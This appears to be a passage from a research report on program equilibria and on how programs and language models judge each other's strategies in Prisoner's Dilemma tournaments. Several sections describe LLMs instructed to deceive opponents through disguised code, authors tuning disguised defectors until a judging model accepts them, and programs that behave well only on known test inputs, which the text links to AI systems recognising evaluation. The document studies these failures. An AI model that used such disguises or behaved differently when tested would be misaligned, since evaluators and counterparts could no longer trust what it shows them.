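The two norms also conflict. A second-order deterrent refuses to cooperate with unconditional cooperators because they help defectors. A protector then refuses to cooperate with the deterrent because it exploits an innocent player. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot each cooperate with FairBot and defect against DefectBot, but they defect against each other and get 0 each.

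Glass modelled selection among nine strategy documents from 2,000 random starting mixtures to see which norm would prevail. In 79.6% of cases, the second-order deterrent survived alongside two other conditional strategies, and the unconditional cooperator nearly disappeared. In the other 20.4%, the protector survived and the unconditional cooperator kept about 17% of the population. The starting shares of the two rival norms alone predicted the outcome 91% of the time.

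Total payoffs in the two outcomes differed by only 0.3%, far less than the rivals lose by fighting. Glass suggests that two well-meaning parties with different codes could fail to cooperate because each correctly sees the other as violating its code.

The split depends heavily on the payoffs. Under strong selection, the protective outcome can sustain itself in this set of documents only if the recipient of a share gains more than four times what the giver loses. That ratio was about five in the model that produced the 20.4%. It is three in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so the same nine strategies would leave only the outcome in which unconditional cooperators disappear. The protective outcome also vanished when about 11% of the strategies' authors cared about everyone's total payoff instead of their own.

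### Why exact copies don't drift

An all-CliqueBot population doesn't have this second-order problem, because CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. A CooperateBot that enters the population earns −1 and a FairBot earns 0, while the CliqueBots earn about 2, so selection removes both. Selection would still remove them if comparing texts lowered each CliqueBot's payoff by less than 2.

PrudentBot refuses CooperateBot but accepts FairBot, which accepts CooperateBot. A stricter program could refuse FairBot as well, but to avoid the same problem it would also need to refuse any program that accepts FairBot, and so on. CliqueBot avoids this regress by accepting only exact copies of itself. A version that compared normal forms would allow some differences in wording, but every program it accepted would still carry out the check.

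CliqueBots lose willing partners. If 40% of a CliqueBot's encounters are with FairBots and the rest are with its own copies, it averages 1.2. Every player could have earned 2 if all of them had submitted FairBot.

The rule that keeps CooperateBots out of a CliqueBot population also keeps out improved versions of CliqueBot. A corrected version is worded differently, so nobody gains by being among the first to switch, and selection favours it only after more than half the population has adopted it.

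## How well programs and language models read each other

Conditional cooperators keep mimics out of a population only if they read their counterparts correctly. The theory assumes they do, but real readers make mistakes. Evidence on how well they read comes from two tournaments in which people wrote programs that could read each other's code, and from later experiments in which language models read code or written strategies.

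### The 2013 tournament

Mennen's tournament on LessWrong had 21 entries. A program that crashed or exceeded the ten-second limit was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored no better than it would have against a defector, so nobody gained by making another program fail.

According to Glass, attempts to analyse the opponent's code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored that code and played at random. Mennen's own post, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), confirms this. Margaret Sy won with a program that defected 80% of the time, and the next two programs cooperated or defected with equal probability.

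However, the ranking came from a single run, and chance had a large effect on it. Three entrants' programs always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected, except against programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
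| selbram | Simulated its opponent, but defected every time in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

In the repeats, the two coin-tossers fell to sixth and seventh place, so the claim that random play beat code reading depends on one lucky run. The repeats also don't show that reading code led to cooperation, because the two programs with the highest averages defected against nearly every opponent.

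Quinn's program was a mimic. Mennen had published an example entry that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, a test that a mimic can pass. Quinn later explained that the mimic cooperated with unconditional cooperators to try to trick programs like Mennen's. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point.

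Selbram's program had less need for tricks. Another commenter checked every program that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One of these programs cooperated because selbram's code contained the word "quine", and would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". That program finished last in both the original run and the repeats.

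Even careful simulation could mispredict the random programs' moves. Suppose a program runs Sy's program once and copies the result. Sy's program cooperates 20% of the time and defects 80% of the time, and its real move is drawn separately from the simulated one. The simulator therefore cooperates with a defector in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of encounters. Against the coin-tossing programs, the figure is 25%.

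Programming mistakes added to the confusion. One entrant's variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's standard command for running code. Several people said they hardly knew the language. The tournament is better evidence of how well hobbyists wrote Scheme than of what a program that reads other programs' code could achieve.

### A string that stands for cooperation

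Isaac King later organised a similar contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Each entry was a JavaScript program of at most 240 characters. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games, so programs could also respond to earlier moves. Mutual cooperation earned each program 2 points per game and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 3 and its opponent 0. King received 62 submissions and removed those that broke the rules or returned errors, leaving 42.

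Filan, who entered and came third, told Oesterheld in February 2026 that many people had used the same strategy. Their programs looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and defected otherwise. He added that this doesn't quite make sense if you think about it hard. One public entry shows the idea in its simplest form:

```js
r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;
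```

Here `c` is the opponent's code and `r` is the move, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The program cooperates if the text "r = 1" appears anywhere in the opponent's code. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, because its own code contains that text.

This program can read its opponent's whole policy, but it checks only one feature of the text. A defector can include that feature without changing what it does. For example, a program that contains `r = 1; r = 0;` passes the test but always defects, because the second instruction overrides the first. The string works like the signal in Robson's secret handshake. Access to the whole policy doesn't protect a program if its test depends on a part that doesn't determine the opponent's move.

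Another public entry contained the same kind of bait:

```js
r = 1; r = (d === 2) ? 1 : ((d < 14) ? 0 : h.every((r) => r.o))
```

The program's first instruction has no effect because the second always replaces the result. The variable `d` is the opponent's number in the order of submission, starting from 0. The program cooperates with number 2, which was tit-for-tat, and defects against all other numbers below 14. It cooperates with later entries until they defect. The string-tester was number 9, so the program defected against it in every game, while the string-tester accepted the program and cooperated in every game. We don't know whether the program's author added "r = 1" to exploit such tests, but it had that effect.

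| Program | Points |
|---|---|
| Simulates the opponent's next three moves (winner) | 85.5 |
| The entry with the overridden "r = 1" | 74.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66.2 |
| Always defects | 57.0 |
| Cooperates if the code contains "r = 1" | 55.0 |
| Cooperates if the code has more than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| Cooperates with its own copy and with code that doesn't contain "Math" | 48.0 |
| Always cooperates | 42.3 |

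Filan thought simple text checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't write anything smarter in 240 characters. These three text-checking programs did worse than DefectBot, which reads nothing. Tit-for-tat did much better than all three by reacting to moves instead of text.

The winner, by an entrant called Multicore, did study its opponents' behaviour. It simulated the opponent's current move and its next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice in a row. If the results were "cooperate, defect, defect", meaning the opponent was willing to cooperate but would punish defection, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defected, which also let it exploit unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. It was the only program to score above 84, the score every program would have earned if all 42 had always cooperated.

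King had provided a function for running other programs, but some entries could detect when they were running inside it and change their behaviour. Multicore avoided this by recreating the tournament's wrapper within the 240 characters, so a simulated opponent ran in the same environment as in a real game. Multicore, the winner, also benefited from four other entries that cooperated only with certain numbers, including its own. An entrant called roma had written three of them to profit from the market by picking a strong program, improving its chances and betting on it, which Multicore had not arranged. Removing the points from such entries would not have changed the order of the top five.

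Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which programs checked for particular words and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. If he meant Mennen's tournament, his memory doesn't match Mennen's post, in which the winner, Sy's program, chose its moves at random. But another program, selbram's, did gain from containing the word "quine".

### Language models as readers of code

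A language model can follow what code does instead of looking for particular words. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured this ability with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines. The model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and running the program gives the correct answer.

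Names and comments, such as a class name like "TitForTat", might reveal the answer with little analysis of the code. In the masked version, the researchers removed the comments and replaced the class names with neutral ones. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced function and variable names with meaningless strings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering by design, and the researchers asked the other models to reason step by step.

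| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Renaming everything in a program would defeat an exact-copy rule, but it lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Reasoning made a larger difference for weaker models. Mistral Small got only 40.2% of the original programs right when it had to answer immediately.

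Even in the best result, 88%, the model misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs. The models made more mistakes on the 85 programs that use randomness. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 95% in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting only about 60% of the time, so even a model that understood its code perfectly could do not much better than guess. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more accurate.

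A model could score perfectly on this benchmark and still fail to recognise a mimic. SPARC's question is again a test with a dummy opponent, and covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. Quinn's 2013 program would cooperate with that opponent in all ten rounds, so a model that answered every question correctly would classify it as cooperative. An inspector needs to know how the program will treat the inspector. The programmers who wrote the library also had no reason to hide what their programs do, because the programs choose moves from the history of play without reading their opponents' code.

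### Programs that language models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. In each match, two copies of Kimi-K2 played ten stages. At each stage, each player wrote a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. Before writing the next program, each player saw its opponent's last program and the results so far. The programs could read each other's current code while they ran.

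The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Each player owns one colour and gains a point for any coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

The researchers gave three types of player different instructions. They told the first to get the highest score, and the cooperative type to do so without manipulating or harming its opponent. They allowed the deceptive type to mislead its opponent and reminded it that the opponent would see its code. If it chose to deceive, it was to describe the trick in its plan and have the programming step carry it out without revealing it in the code.

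Another model, GPT-4o, classified what each program was trying to do. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to make frequent use of feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead the opponent. The cooperative players concentrated on defences. The deceptive players did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. Both they and the plain score-maximisers exploited the cooperative players, but only moderately.

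In one example from the Coin Game, a language model playing deceptively faced an opponent whose greedy rule it could predict exactly, so it planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this, it planned to reuse the opponent's helper functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", add a decoy function that was never really used, and describe the program in a comment as a slightly improved greedy rule.

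The finished program simulates the opponent, but most of the disguise is missing. It has no decoy function and no misleading comment, possibly because the instructions for the programming step forbade comments. Anyone who reads its final loop can see that it works out the opponent's reply to each possible move. GPT-4o had the secret plan as well as the code, so its count of feints measures how often players intended to mislead, not how often a player who saw only the code would have been fooled.

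The programs' use of their opponent's code while running also fell sharply after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players soon settled on short programs resembling tit-for-tat, which don't need to read code because they can answer a defection in the next round. The cooperation in these matches is therefore weak evidence about one-shot encounters, where reading the opponent's code is the only protection.

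Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated how the three types would fare under selection. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture was. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive players was stable.

In a smaller experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that would judge its opponent by how similar their code was, without agreeing on a text beforehand. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves would almost certainly have defected in every round.

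It is unclear how much of this came from reading code. The instructions suggested counting words such as "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE", which is another marker test, and falling back on tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round. Neither program in a match was trying to cheat, so the experiment didn't test whether a defector would pass.

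### Nine written strategies and one judge

If a program passes its opponent's code to a language model and follows the model's advice, the program itself contributes little. Glass's dictator game therefore uses written strategies instead of programs. Its nine strategy documents total about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, decided how each document would treat each of the others and a copy of itself, making 81 decisions in all.

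In the table, S means the row document shares with the column document, and T means it takes everything. The last column gives each document's average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, if sharing counts as cooperating.

| Document | Shares if the other | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mirror | would share with Mirror | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 1.78 |
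| 2. Cooperation coalition | cooperates, but not too generously | S | S | T | S | T | T | T | T | T | 2.00 |
| 3. Chivalry | would share with an unconditional sharer | S | T | S | T | S | S | T | S | T | 1.78 |
| 4. Conditional cooperator | has a norm of reciprocity | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T | 1.56 |
| 5. Anti-exploiter | seems kind or cooperative | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 1.44 |
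| 6. Universalizability | would share with its own copies | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 1.44 |
| 7. Intelligence | bases its decision on the recipient | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T | 1.22 |
| 8. Generous | (always shares) | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | 0.67 |
| 9. Selfish | (never shares) | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | 0.33 |

With Glass's own payoffs, which make receiving a share more valuable, Mirror came first with 59.06 points, just ahead of Cooperation coalition with 59.01.

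Only Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry were undominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well as any of them against every document in the set and better against at least one. These three and Selfish are the only documents that never share with a document that takes from them.

Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence all share with Cooperation coalition and get nothing back, even though the coalition's document clearly describes whom it punishes. The coalition passes their tests because it cooperates with some others, would share with its own copies and bases its decisions on the recipient. These tests concern the coalition's general character, whereas Mirror's test concerns what the other document would do to Mirror. The three tests are unsound, so Opus 4.6 could apply them exactly as written and still accept a document that takes everything.

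### What judgement gains and loses

A language model can recognise a norm of reciprocity in many different wordings, so two authors don't have to agree on exact wording. Glass describes this robustness to paraphrase as the main advantage over comparing code. The small effect of renaming in SPARC is consistent with this, but Glass's own check changed the reader and kept the documents' wording the same.

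For that check, two other models repeated all 81 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 (97.5%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78 (96.3%). Sol and Fable agreed on 93.8%. Fable's safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight of its decisions, so a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, made those instead.

All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether Cooperation coalition should treat Anti-exploiter as too generous. These cases can affect the main result. If the coalition shared with Anti-exploiter, Anti-exploiter would do exactly as well as Mirror against every document and would no longer be dominated.

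The models also had to decide what Mirror does when it meets its own copy, which the documents leave open. Each copy shares if the other would, so the text is consistent with both sharing or both taking. Löb's theorem determines the answer for two FairBots, but no proof settles it for two Mirrors. All three models chose sharing. Glass argues that the author of such a document must have intended this, since a rule of reciprocity that always ended in mutual taking would defeat its own purpose.

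When a model misreads a document, the error harms that document more than the one applying the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, wrongly rejecting a cooperator saves the rejecting document 1 and deprives the cooperator of 3. An author therefore has a strong reason to write a strategy that is easy to classify, just as a program facing DupocBot benefits from making its cooperation easy to prove.

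Glass's tournament also avoids a problem that separate agents would face, because a single model makes all the decisions. When the model follows Mirror and predicts the decision it would make under another document, it is predicting its own later decision. If one player used Sol and the other used Fable, the two models would disagree on about one decision in sixteen, so the model following Mirror could share while the model following the other document took.

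The model carries out whatever a document says, so no document can misrepresent its author's behaviour. An author who writes "I always SHARE" will share. Anyone inspecting the whole policy therefore reads the same text that determines the move. The tournament's rules also banned secret handshakes. Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works, and that investigators outside the game may face a system optimising for how it appears in their tests.

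### When the author can test the reader

Suppose a reader wrongly accepts 12% of defectors and wrongly rejects 12% of cooperators. SPARC doesn't report these two rates separately, but o4-mini's overall error rate is roughly 12%. When two cooperators read each other, each accepts the other with probability 0.88, so each averages 3 × 0.88 − 0.88 = 1.76. A defector averages 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. Cooperation is therefore clearly the better choice if defectors are accepted only through random mistakes.

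But an author with access to the same model can test a disguised defector first and submit it only if the model classifies it as a cooperator. Otherwise, they submit a real cooperator and average 1.76. This example assumes that each new draft has a 12% chance of being misclassified and that the model always classifies the same text the same way.

| Drafts tested | Chance that at least one fools the model | Author's average payoff |
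|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.91 |
| 10 | 72% | 2.65 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 3.00 |

Private testing raises the author's payoff at any error rate above zero, as long as drafts are easy to write and test. The real chance of success could be lower than 12%, because drafts by one author may fail for the same reason, or higher, because the author can study the model's reasoning and improve the draft that came closest. None of these experiments measured that chance, because none let an author keep revising a defector until it fooled a language model deciding whether to cooperate.

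Asking several models would help only if they made different mistakes. Glass's three models agreed closely, which shows that they read honest documents in much the same way. If they also share blind spots, a disguise that fools one is likely to fool the others.

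## What partial inspection does to the argument

The argument for inspecting whole policies assumes that the inspector reads everything the counterpart's move depends on. If the inspector sees only part of the policy, a mimic can fool it even if it makes no mistakes. The outcome then depends on whether the part it sees would change if the counterpart switched to defecting.

### What each program learns about the other

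Duclaux and colleagues describe partial inspection with a transparency map, a function from the program a player submits to the information the other player's program receives about it. In their version, the other program receives a belief, which is a list of the programs it might be facing with a probability for each, and must choose its move from that belief alone.

Let τ₂(*p*₁) be what player 2's program learns when player 1 submits *p*₁, and let τ₁(*p*₂) be the reverse. Player 1 then receives

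*u*₁( *p*₁(τ₁(*p*₂)), *p*₂(τ₂(*p*₁)) )

This is the earlier formula for a program game, except that each program reads a belief instead of a text. Transparency is full if the belief always identifies the true program with certainty, and zero if every program produces the same belief. With zero transparency, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. Mutual defection is an equilibrium under every transparency map, because a program that always defects does so whatever belief it reads.

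### Changes that nobody can see

An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that doesn't change anything its counterpart observes. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program *p* the player might submit, every belief *b* that *p* might receive and every move *x*, there is a program *r* that produces the same belief in the counterpart as *p* does and plays *x* when it receives *b*.

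If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game provably has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game. "Pure" means that neither player chooses at random.

1. Take an equilibrium in which the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the programs make the moves *a*₁ and *a*₂.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best move against *a*₂, and let *b* be the belief that *p*₁ receives about *p*₂. By assumption, some program *r* looks the same as *p*₁ to player 2's program and plays *x* when it receives *b*.
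3. Suppose player 1 submits *r* instead. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *a*₂. Player 2 hasn't changed programs, so *r* receives *b* and plays *x*.
4. Player 1 now gets the highest payoff available against *a*₂. In an equilibrium no switch can raise a player's payoff, so *a*₁ must already have been a best move against *a*₂.
5. The same reasoning shows that *a*₂ is a best move against *a*₁. The two moves are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
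6. In the other direction, take any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game and let each player submit a program that always makes its equilibrium move. Neither program reacts to anything, so neither player gains by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is mutual defection. This holds even if only one player has undetectable deviations. Steps 1 to 4 show that this player defects in any pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but could get at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so both defect.

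The theorem requires every belief the counterpart might receive to fit at least two programs, one for each move, so a library of eight programs can produce at most four different beliefs. Under full transparency each belief fits only one program, so the theorem doesn't apply. But a particular pair of cooperating programs can fail under a much weaker condition. There only needs to be one program that looks the same as one of the pair and defects in this encounter.

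### One fact can be enough

A player can't necessarily deviate undetected just because most of their policy is hidden. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, showed that players can cooperate when each sees only which of two classes the other's strategy belongs to.

Classes avoid the contradictions of complete transparency. If players could respond in any way to each other's exact strategies, *n* strategies would allow 2ⁿ ways of responding, so no list of strategies would be complete. With two classes, a strategy specifies one move against each class, so there are four strategies.

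The table shows two ways of dividing the strategies into two classes. Wärneryd's division depends on how a strategy treats class 1. In the alternative, class 1 contains the strategies that treat both classes alike, and class 2 contains the rest.

| Strategy | Move against class 1 | Move against class 2 | Wärneryd's division | Alternative division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | 1 | 1 |
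| Cooperate with class 1 only | C | D | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperate with class 2 only | D | C | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | D | D | 2 | 1 |

Under Wärneryd's division, two players who cooperate only with class 1 are in equilibrium. Both are in class 1, so both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who wants to defect against class 1 has to choose a strategy from class 2. The other player sees the change and defects, and the deviating player gets 0.

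Under the alternative division, two players who cooperate only with class 2 would also cooperate with each other. But one of them could switch to cooperating only with class 1. That strategy is also in class 2, so the other player would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 3. Against an opponent from either class, each class contains a strategy that cooperates and one that defects, so both players can switch to defecting without being detected, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

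Both divisions reveal the same amount of information, namely which of two equally sized classes the counterpart's strategy belongs to, but only Wärneryd's reveals how that strategy treats cooperators. A player doesn't need to recognise exact copies of its own strategy, or even to tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one. Wärneryd showed that with more classes, players can come as close as they like to almost every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

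The class has to be determined from the strategy itself. As Wärneryd points out, players who reported their own classes would have an incentive to lie, so a self-reported class is only a marker.

### Catching some mimics

Wärneryd's players always see the correct class. He mentions earlier work by the economists Levine and Pesendorfer on players who observe a signal about each other's strategies before they play. Such a signal can sometimes be wrong, but cooperation may still survive if the signal is right often enough.

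Suppose an honest program cooperates with every counterpart it accepts. It rejects a mimic with probability *d*, and it wrongly rejects another honest program with probability *f*. A mimic gets 3 from an honest program that accepts it and 0 otherwise:

mimic's average payoff = 3(1 − *d*)

When two honest programs meet, each gains 3 if the other accepts it and loses 1 if it accepts the other:

honest program's average payoff = 3(1 − *f*) − (1 − *f*) = 2(1 − *f*)

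A player facing an honest program has no reason to submit a mimic if 2(1 − *f*) is at least 3(1 − *d*), which means

*d* ≥ (1 + 2*f*)/3

A mimic must be accepted at most two thirds as often as an honest program. If honest programs never reject each other, catching one mimic in three is enough. If they reject each other 10% of the time, *d*, the share of mimics caught, has to be at least 0.4.

A population needs better detection than this, because mimics that get through also lower the honest programs' payoffs. If honest programs make up a share *h* of the population and mimics the rest, the honest programs do better only if

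*h* > (1 − *d*) / (2(*d* − *f*))

when *d* is greater than *f*. The table uses *f* = 0.1, so honest programs average 1.8 with each other.

| Chance of catching a mimic | Mimic's payoff against an honest program | Honest program's payoff against a mimic | Share of honest programs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.7 | mimics always do better |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | more than 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.3 | more than 25% |
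| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | more than 6.25% |

Unlike FairBot, an honest program with an imperfect test gets less than 0 against mimics, so honest programs have to be fairly common before they can spread.

Repeating the test can help. With *d* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, a mimic averages 2.1 and an honest program averages 1.8. If each program has to pass two independent tests, a mimic passes both 49% of the time and averages 1.47, while honest programs accept each other 81% of the time and average 1.62. Honest programs then do better than mimics, although the extra rejections lower their own average. But as with asking several language models, this works only if the tests make different mistakes.

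### Mimics built for a known test

An author who knows the test can choose the mimic it catches least often, so the condition on *d* must hold for every mimic people can write.

Suppose a program will face one of 100 equally likely situations. An inspector tests its move in 40 of them and accepts the program only if it cooperates in all 40. An author submits a program that cooperates in 40 situations and defects in the other 60.

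If the inspector picks the 40 situations at random after the author submits the program, its chance of passing is less than one in 10²⁸. Even a program that defects in a single situation fails 40% of the time. It averages 0.6 × 2.01, or about 1.21, so its author would do better with an honest program, which gets 2.

If the author knows the 40 situations beforehand, the program can cooperate in exactly those and defect everywhere else. It always passes, and averages

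0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6

The inspector runs the same number of tests in both cases, but *d* falls from almost 1 to 0. Duclaux and colleagues use this kind of testing as an example of how deviations can go undetected, because a program can change its behaviour on any input outside the test set. Keeping the test inputs secret doesn't help if a program can distinguish them from inputs in a real encounter. This is the worry about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

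A mimic is undetectable if the test rejects it as often as it rejects the honest program, so *d* = *f*. The mimic then earns 3(1 − *f*) and the honest program earns 2(1 − *f*). A stricter test lowers both payoffs by the same proportion, so the mimic earns more until the test rejects everyone.

### Seeing only a similarity score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied an even narrower form of inspection in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Each policy receives a single number measuring how differently the two policies make the present decision. A mediator who has inspected both policies might supply this number, or the agents might infer it from evidence such as a shared code base.

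In their main example, each player chooses a threshold θ. The policy cooperates if the number it sees is at most θ and defects otherwise. Player *i* sees

|θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*ᵢ

where *Z*ᵢ is random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent for each player. Suppose the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4. They differ by 1/4, so player 1 cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4 and player 2 if its noise is at most 1/2. Player 1 therefore cooperates 25% of the time and player 2 cooperates 50% of the time. With the payoffs used here, player 1 averages 3 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and player 2 averages 0.25.

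If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount Δ in order to defect more. The thresholds now differ by Δ, which makes both players more likely to defect. Player 1 cooperates with probability 1 − 2Δ, because its threshold has fallen and the number it sees has risen. Player 2's threshold hasn't moved, so it cooperates with probability 1 − Δ. Player 1's average payoff is

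3(1 − Δ) − (1 − 2Δ) = 2 − Δ

Lowering the threshold further doesn't help either, so neither player gains by moving away from a threshold of 1, and full cooperation is an equilibrium. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, so two players can get stuck at 0.3, where each cooperates 30% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.6. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both players defect.

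The shape of the noise matters in this example, but the amount doesn't, because players can double their thresholds if the noise doubles. If the noise has no upper limit, even exact copies will sometimes look very different, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. To avoid ever defecting by mistake, players would have to cooperate whatever number they saw, and then either could switch to always defecting and get a payoff of 3.

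### What the two theorems establish

By the paper's folk theorem, a suitable score, even one that is only ever 0 or 1, can sustain any pair of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure against a punishing opponent. In the proof, the score is 0 if both players submit their prescribed policies and 1 otherwise. These policies play the agreed strategies at 0 and punish at 1. The score does the exact matching that CliqueBot does for itself. The theorem shows that one number can carry enough information, but not that an ordinary measure of similarity would.

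A second theorem covers more natural scores. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The score must treat the players alike and rate no policy as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it. It must also allow for policies so different that their score gives no information about what they will do.

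Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without being worse for the other. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by copying the other's policy. This rules out payoffs like the 0.5 and 2.5 that programs can sustain when they read each other's full text.

### What a mimic has to do to the score

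In the threshold example, a player can't defect more without changing its threshold, which raises the measured difference that the other player sees. A mimic needs to defect in the real encounter while keeping that difference small.

A mimic can easily exploit a score that averages over many situations. Suppose the score is the share of 100 situations in which two policies make different moves, plus the same noise as before. A mimic copies the honest policy in 99 situations and defects in the one that the players are about to face. The policies differ by only 0.01 before noise, so an honest policy with a threshold of 1 cooperates 99% of the time, and the mimic averages 2.97. With *N* situations it averages 3(1 − 1/*N*), which is more than 2 whenever *N* is greater than 3. The score is therefore useful only if it mainly measures behavior in the situation the players are about to face.

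*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* contains a more general version of this problem, in which policies become gradually less cooperative as the score rises. On seeing a score *x*, a policy cooperates with probability 1 − *x*/*a*, and it never cooperates if *x* is above *a*. The measured difference is the average gap between the two policies' probabilities over all scores from 0 to *K*, plus noise between 0 and ε. With the payoffs used here, and *a* greater than ε, two such policies are in equilibrium if and only if

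*aK*/ε ≤ 2

If *a* is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, for example, *K* can be at most 1. A mimic changes its behaviour only at the scores it expects to see, which cover a range of width ε. When *K* is larger, the average includes more scores that will never come up, so the change affects the average less.

A mimic could also interfere with the measurement. If it can make its counterpart receive a score of 0 more than two thirds of the time, mimicry is advantageous, as it is with a faked copy of CliqueBot's text.

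### Neural networks that see a score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on a score. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing each of the two moves with a mathematical function of ten inputs. The closer a network's output was to one function, the more it cooperated, and the closer it was to the other, the more it defected. Full mutual cooperation earned each network −1 and full mutual defection −5. The score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on randomly chosen inputs, plus noise.

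The networks took turns adjusting their weights in small steps, each raising its own payoff while the other stayed fixed. In 26 runs that started from random weights, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar policies raises a network's payoff only if its counterpart already does the same, so networks that start at random have nothing to gain from it.

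The researchers then added a training stage before the networks met, in which each network played against exact copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate at low scores and defect at high ones. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two networks in a run usually earned almost the same amount, as the second theorem would suggest.

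The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the preparation, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they began training against each other. This later training was a mild test against mimicry, because it rewarded a network for any small change that let it defect more without losing too much of the other's cooperation. Some cooperation survived, but no one trained a separately designed defector to keep the score low. The paper warns that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for uncooperative opponents that have also been trained.

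### How much transparency the simulated programs needed

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency using the same library of eight programs as in their full-transparency simulations. They gave each program a caution level α. A cautious version of DupocBot checks by proof which programs in its belief about its counterpart would cooperate with it, and cooperates if their probabilities add up to at least α. If its belief is 75% DupocBot, 10% CooperateBot and 15% DefectBot, the total is 85%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9.

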